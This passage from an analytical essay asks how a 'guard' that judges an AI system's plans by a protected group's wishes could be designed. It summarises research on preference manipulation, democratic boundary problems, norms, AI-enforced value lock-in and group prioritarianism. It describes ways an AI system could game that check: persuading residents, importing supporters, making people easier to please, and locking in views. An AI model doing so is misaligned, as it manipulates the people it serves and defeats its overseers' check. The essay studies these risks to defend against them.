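How far the second premise holds depends on what the system can do. A system that manages land and answers residents' questions may be able to persuade people and help them move house, but a program that only checks proofs can do neither.

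The third premise fails for a system that gains nothing from approval. But it can hold for a system that doesn't want power over people, if changing a person's preferences would make them easier to please. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied a simple case in which an AI system can change a person's preferences once, permanently. They proved that a system built to maximise the person's satisfaction will make the change if it plans far enough ahead and the person would on average be more satisfied afterwards than the system could ever make them without the change.

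Even if all three premises are true, protecting the description is not enough. The designers could store the word "resident" in a file that the system cannot alter, and the system could still help 21 supporters of the data centre move in. The designers also have to fix the facts that the description refers to, or make changes in those facts irrelevant. The argument only gives a reason to stop the guarded system from changing the group, not to stop the residents from doing so.

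### A list of everyone alive on a given date

The simplest remedy is to replace the description of the protected group with a list of its members. If the town's guard protects the 100 adults who lived there on a certain day, new arrivals and copies of AI systems don't affect its verdict.

The designers must then decide what happens when someone on the list dies. If the dead no longer count, killing opponents still works. If the guard keeps counting their last recorded preferences, killing them gains nothing, but within about ninety years almost everyone on the list will be dead, so almost nobody living in the town will have a say.

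The designers could add members' children to the protected group as they grow up. That would include later generations but permanently exclude immigrants and their descendants, so the group would become a hereditary class.

Another option is to appoint people to speak for future generations. Paul Bowman's *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022) summarises the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's proposal for "guardian angels" who would vote in the interests of future people. Whoever appointed them would have enormous power. If future people outnumbered the living by ten to one and each had a vote, their representatives would cast 91% of the votes.

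Arrhenius also found that, with these representatives, some versions of the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say lead to total utilitarianism. On this view, the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, however it is distributed. Designers who wanted a neutral way to include future people could therefore commit the guard to a controversial moral theory.

### The consent of the present members

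The guard could instead accept any change to the group that its current members approve. The mayor then could not cut the list to three people without the other residents' agreement, and the 60 who want to keep the wood could refuse to admit 21 opponents.

But someone has to choose the first members. Political theorists call this the boundary problem: a vote can't settle who may vote, because someone must already have decided who may take part in it. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, distinguish three versions of the problem ("demos" means the people entitled to take part):

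- **Procedural:** a decision is democratic only if people chose its rules democratically, and chose the rules for that earlier decision democratically, and so on without end.
- **Conceptual:** the concept of democracy does not determine who belongs to the demos.
- **Value-focused:** the reasons for wanting democracy do not determine it either.

They argue that each version has a solution. Against the procedural version, they imagine a monarch who introduces fair rules for public debate and voting just before giving up power. If the people then debate an issue and vote unanimously, their decision is democratic even though nobody voted on the rules. They also think a decision can be democratic even if the concept of democracy leaves membership open. On the third version, at least some accounts of why democracy is valuable indicate who should belong, although they differ on who that is.

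Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson quote the political theorist Robert Goodin, who wrote in 2007 that if democratic theory set no standard for membership, people could not "offend against democratic principles by organizing the demos in any manner" they chose. The mayor's list of three would then be as democratic as any other. If their reply is right, designers may choose the first members without a vote, but they need a good reason for their choice.

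Theorists disagree about what a good reason would be. One popular answer, the all-affected principle, gives a say to everyone a decision affects. Another, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to everyone the rules bind. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds neither satisfactory and argues that theorists must also consider where decisions apply and which issues a group may decide. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* rejects five reasons, including self-government and fairness, for thinking that being affected by a decision gives someone a right to take part in it.

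Both principles would also include far more people than most voters expect. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin points out that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad who counterfeit the state's currency or plan terrorism. If everyone bound by a law should have a say in it, many of those foreigners should have a vote, at least on those laws.

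The all-affected principle creates a further problem for a guard, because the system that writes a plan partly decides whom the plan affects. Suppose the town's system adds to its plan a small payment to 21 people in the next town. Those people are now affected, so they have a say, and they will probably support the data centre.

Asking for the members' consent prevents that trick, but the system could still persuade the members. If it can talk 11 residents into supporting the data centre, it may also be able to talk them into admitting new members who support it.

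### Preferences from before the system's influence

To deal with persuasion, the guard could judge plans by what people wanted before the system influenced them. Carroll and colleagues examined this idea formally. The usual model of a learning system has a single reward function, which scores each step from one situation to the next. In their model, the scores also depend on the person's outlook, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so designers have to decide whose outlook will score each step:

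total by current outlook = sum over all steps t of R(step t, scored by θ at time t)

total by initial outlook = sum over all steps t of R(step t, scored by θ at time 0)

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially gives being shown them a score of −100, but once he believes them, he gives it +100. If being left alone scores 0, the two totals are:

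| Steps of showing Bob conspiracy theories | Total by his current outlook | Total by his initial outlook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 |

A system that uses his current outlook will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead, but one that uses his initial outlook will not.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model could also describe a group's combined preferences. In the town, the guard would keep using the original 60–40 split, whatever the system told residents afterwards.

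This works well only if the initial preferences were good. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when the system starts, the system will keep him believing them, and will try to change his mind back if he stops. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob again later may not help, because by then the system may have kept him from changing his mind.

A system that serves people's initial preferences can still have reason to influence them. For example, Derek's greatest ambition might be to become a poet, even though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves that ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one, however unhappy he was.

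Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose preferences to use:

| Preferences used to judge the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| Those the person had at the start | The system may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
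| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on them, and may still have reason to influence people |
| Current ones, as long as the system doesn't change how they develop | The system may be able to do very little |
| Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Quick forms of influence, such as clickbait, still pay |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it |
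| Every set the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing is acceptable |

The last option requires that, for every outlook θ the person could come to have,

expected score of the system's behaviour under θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing under θ

Under this test, a tutor may change what a student wants if the student's earlier and later selves both consider the result at least as good as having no tutor. But Bob judges the conspiracy theories differently under his two outlooks, so only doing nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious system or make difficult judgments about which kinds of influence are legitimate. Their examples are simple and assume that designers know how people's preferences will change. In practice, designers would have to estimate this, which makes the choice harder.

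The town's guard could use the preferences residents would have had without the system, which would allow for ordinary changes of mind, but nobody can observe those preferences. Initial preferences are easier to record, but people who grew up with the system have none from before it influenced them.

Old preferences may therefore be more useful as a warning sign than as the standard for the final verdict. If the residents' views shifted sharply on the data centre but hardly at all on other subjects, someone should find out what the system had been telling them. This way, the guard would not have to assume that everyone who changed their mind had been manipulated.

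### A say over what concerns oneself

Changing a majority is valuable because a majority can decide almost anything about anyone. Another remedy limits that power by giving each person a say in whether other people's preferences about them count. The guard counts someone's preference about Steve only if it shows concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would agree to counting it.

This would exclude the 1% in the earlier example who wanted to create a hell for everyone else, so they could no longer demand concessions for giving up that wish. It would also give the guard a reason of its own to object to killing people to change the group. A wish for Steve's death is a preference about Steve, and he is very unlikely to agree that it should count.

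The rule works best for matters that clearly concern one person, but most public decisions concern many. If the data centre needed the approval of every resident it concerned, one refusal would stop it. Even if each person had an independent 99% chance of approving a plan, 100 people would all approve it only 37% of the time, and 1,000 people only about 0.004%. Carroll and colleagues found the same problem when every possible outlook had to accept the result. Deadlock also favours whoever likes things as they are, and a person whose consent is essential can demand a lot in exchange for it.

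Designers could limit the rule to a few personal matters, such as people's bodies, homes and private lives. They would then need another rule for the wood, and if they chose majority voting, the system would again gain by changing the majority. The exception for concern about someone's well-being can also be abused, because a person who sincerely believes that suffering will save Steve's soul can claim concern for him.

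### Norms instead of preferences

A guard does not have to count preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their social roles, such as the standards of a good assistant. They think preferences are a poor basis because people's preferences change, depend on context and don't capture everything they value. Someone may value both a friendship and a career without a fixed rate of exchange between them.

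In the town example, the guard could treat the system as a trustee of public land. The norms for that role might require the system to keep the wood open to everyone, publish its plans, and stay out of any campaign about them. Bringing in 21 supporters of the data centre would then not change the guard's judgement, because the guard would check whether the system had followed those norms, not how many people agreed with it.

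Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that "all relevant stakeholders" should negotiate and agree on the norms. But this phrase is another description of a group, so someone must still decide who is relevant and how to resolve disagreements. Custom can't settle these questions either, because for centuries the accepted norms for many social roles required women to obey their husbands and servants to accept their lower status.

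The remedy still makes manipulation harder. The town might negotiate the trustee's norms in public once every few years, while the system proposes plans every week. Changing the population for one vote would no longer win approval for a particular plan. The system or its owner would have to influence the negotiation, which people can watch more closely than hundreds of routine decisions. Giving people final authority over guards has the same advantage.

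Norms also have to be specific enough for a guard to apply. "Act as a good trustee" leaves almost everything to the guard's judgment. But an overly rigid norm, such as "never cut down more than ten trees a year", could force the guard to block felling that would save the wood from disease.

### The case against a permanent definition

Permanently fixing the protected group would also preserve its designers' mistakes about whom to include. Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832 gave more men the vote but still excluded most men and all women. If Parliament could have built a guard that protected the voters of 1832 and their chosen successors forever, everyone else would have remained under their power.

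Existing voters can't be relied on to correct such mistakes. Goodin describes how the newspaper *Poor Man's Guardian* predicted before the Act that people who gained their freedom would help others gain theirs. Instead, middle-class people who gained the vote tended to defend institutions they had previously attacked. Extending the vote makes each existing vote count for less, so existing voters have a reason to refuse.

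Digital minds may be the next group with a claim to inclusion. According to Bowman, the political theorists Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg found that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle rules out AI systems simply for being AI. To qualify, an AI system would have to meet certain standards of agency (the ability to act for itself) and patiency (the capacity to be wronged or benefited). They consider it uncertain whether any AI system ever will. That uncertainty is a reason neither to include today's systems automatically nor to exclude all future ones.

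An AI-enforced definition could also last far longer than any human law. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) considers what would become possible with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that an institution run by such systems could:

- store its values in complete AI minds, which could apply them to situations its founders never imagined;
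- keep many copies, so that damage to a few would not matter;
- put major decisions to a fresh copy that still has the original values;
- have many systems judge the same question and follow the majority.

Keeping several copies of a record protects it well against random damage. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage, a majority will be damaged about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% of the time with five.

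Past governments have fallen because of foreign invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technologies and ideas, and rebellion. AI systems would not age, and they could replace soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. Forethought thinks an institution that relied on them and had no serious military or economic rival could pursue its original values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

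This is a claim about what is feasible, not what is likely. It assumes that developers learn to give AI systems the values they intend, which they can't yet do reliably. Forethought is more confident that copies could preserve those values than that the values would never drift. The changes that brought down governments also helped to end many unjust exclusions, so a guard that outlasted every generation, government and protest movement would remove most of the ways people have corrected such mistakes.

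Forethought argues that some stability may be necessary to protect basic rights or to prevent someone from permanently imposing worse values. It suggests that an institution could resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

The argument for fixing the group only requires that the guarded system be unable to influence who is in it. The town could therefore let residents change the list of protected people through two referendums held five years apart, with voters using information that didn't come from the system. A brief campaign of false reports would probably not sway both votes. But people outside the list would still depend on the votes of those on it, so they would need another way to press their claims, such as a court that could order the town to admit them.

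### Shares for humans and AI systems

If digital minds did have a claim, a guard could give weight to groups instead of individuals, to avoid rewarding whoever made the most copies. *Group prioritarianism* (Hong, 2024) develops this idea for dividing resources between humans and AI systems. Its theory is about which outcomes are best and does not supply a voting rule, but a guard could use it to judge a proposed division.

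Hong assumes that the resources needed for one happy person could support ten AI systems with 100 times as much well-being each, which would make AI systems 1,000 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into well-being. Under most theories that value only well-being, it would then be best to give everything to the AI systems. This includes ordinary prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for worse-off individuals, because replacing one happy person with ten far happier AI systems still increases the weighted total.

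Group prioritarianism applies the extra weight to groups:

overall good = g(total human well-being) + g(total AI well-being)

where g is a curve that rises more and more slowly, so each additional unit of well-being adds less if the group already has a lot. Let x be the percentage of resources that goes to humans and y the percentage that goes to AI systems. If g is a square root, the best division makes

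√x + √(1,000y)

as large as possible, with x + y = 100. The answer gives AI systems 1,000 times as much as humans, so humans get about 0.1%. If g is a logarithm, the total is

ln x + ln(1,000y) = ln x + ln y + ln 1,000

The last term is the same however the resources are divided, so the AI systems' efficiency makes no difference and each group gets half.

| Curve used for g | Human share if AI systems are 1,000 times as efficient | Human share if they are 10,000 times as efficient |
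|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Fourth root | 9% | 4% |
| Logarithm | 50% | 50% |

With a logarithmic curve, making more copies would not reduce the human share, because the copies would have to divide the AI systems' half among themselves, so copying would lose its main advantage. But the theory doesn't determine which curve to use, and humanity could get half of all resources or a thousandth depending on the choice. Even 0.1% of the universe's resources might be plenty for humanity, though 0.1% of Earth's resources would be very little.

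The theory also depends on how people draw the groups. If humans and AI systems form one group, the AI systems get everything again. If humans form one group and AI systems form nine, a logarithm gives each group an equal share and leaves humans with 10%. Someone who can no longer gain by copying AI systems could therefore gain by dividing them into more groups.

Hong replies that not every division is morally relevant. A useful sign that one is relevant is that group membership explains large differences in well-being, as it does between humans and highly efficient AI systems but not between people with different surnames. Hong adds that making every new AI system a separate group isn't really possible, because people would have to treat each one completely differently. But nine groups would be much easier to create than a million. The systems' owners could give each group different rights,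 work and living conditions, then argue that each deserved its own share. Hong leaves a full theory of which groups count to future work, so a guard using this method would still need someone to decide which ones do.
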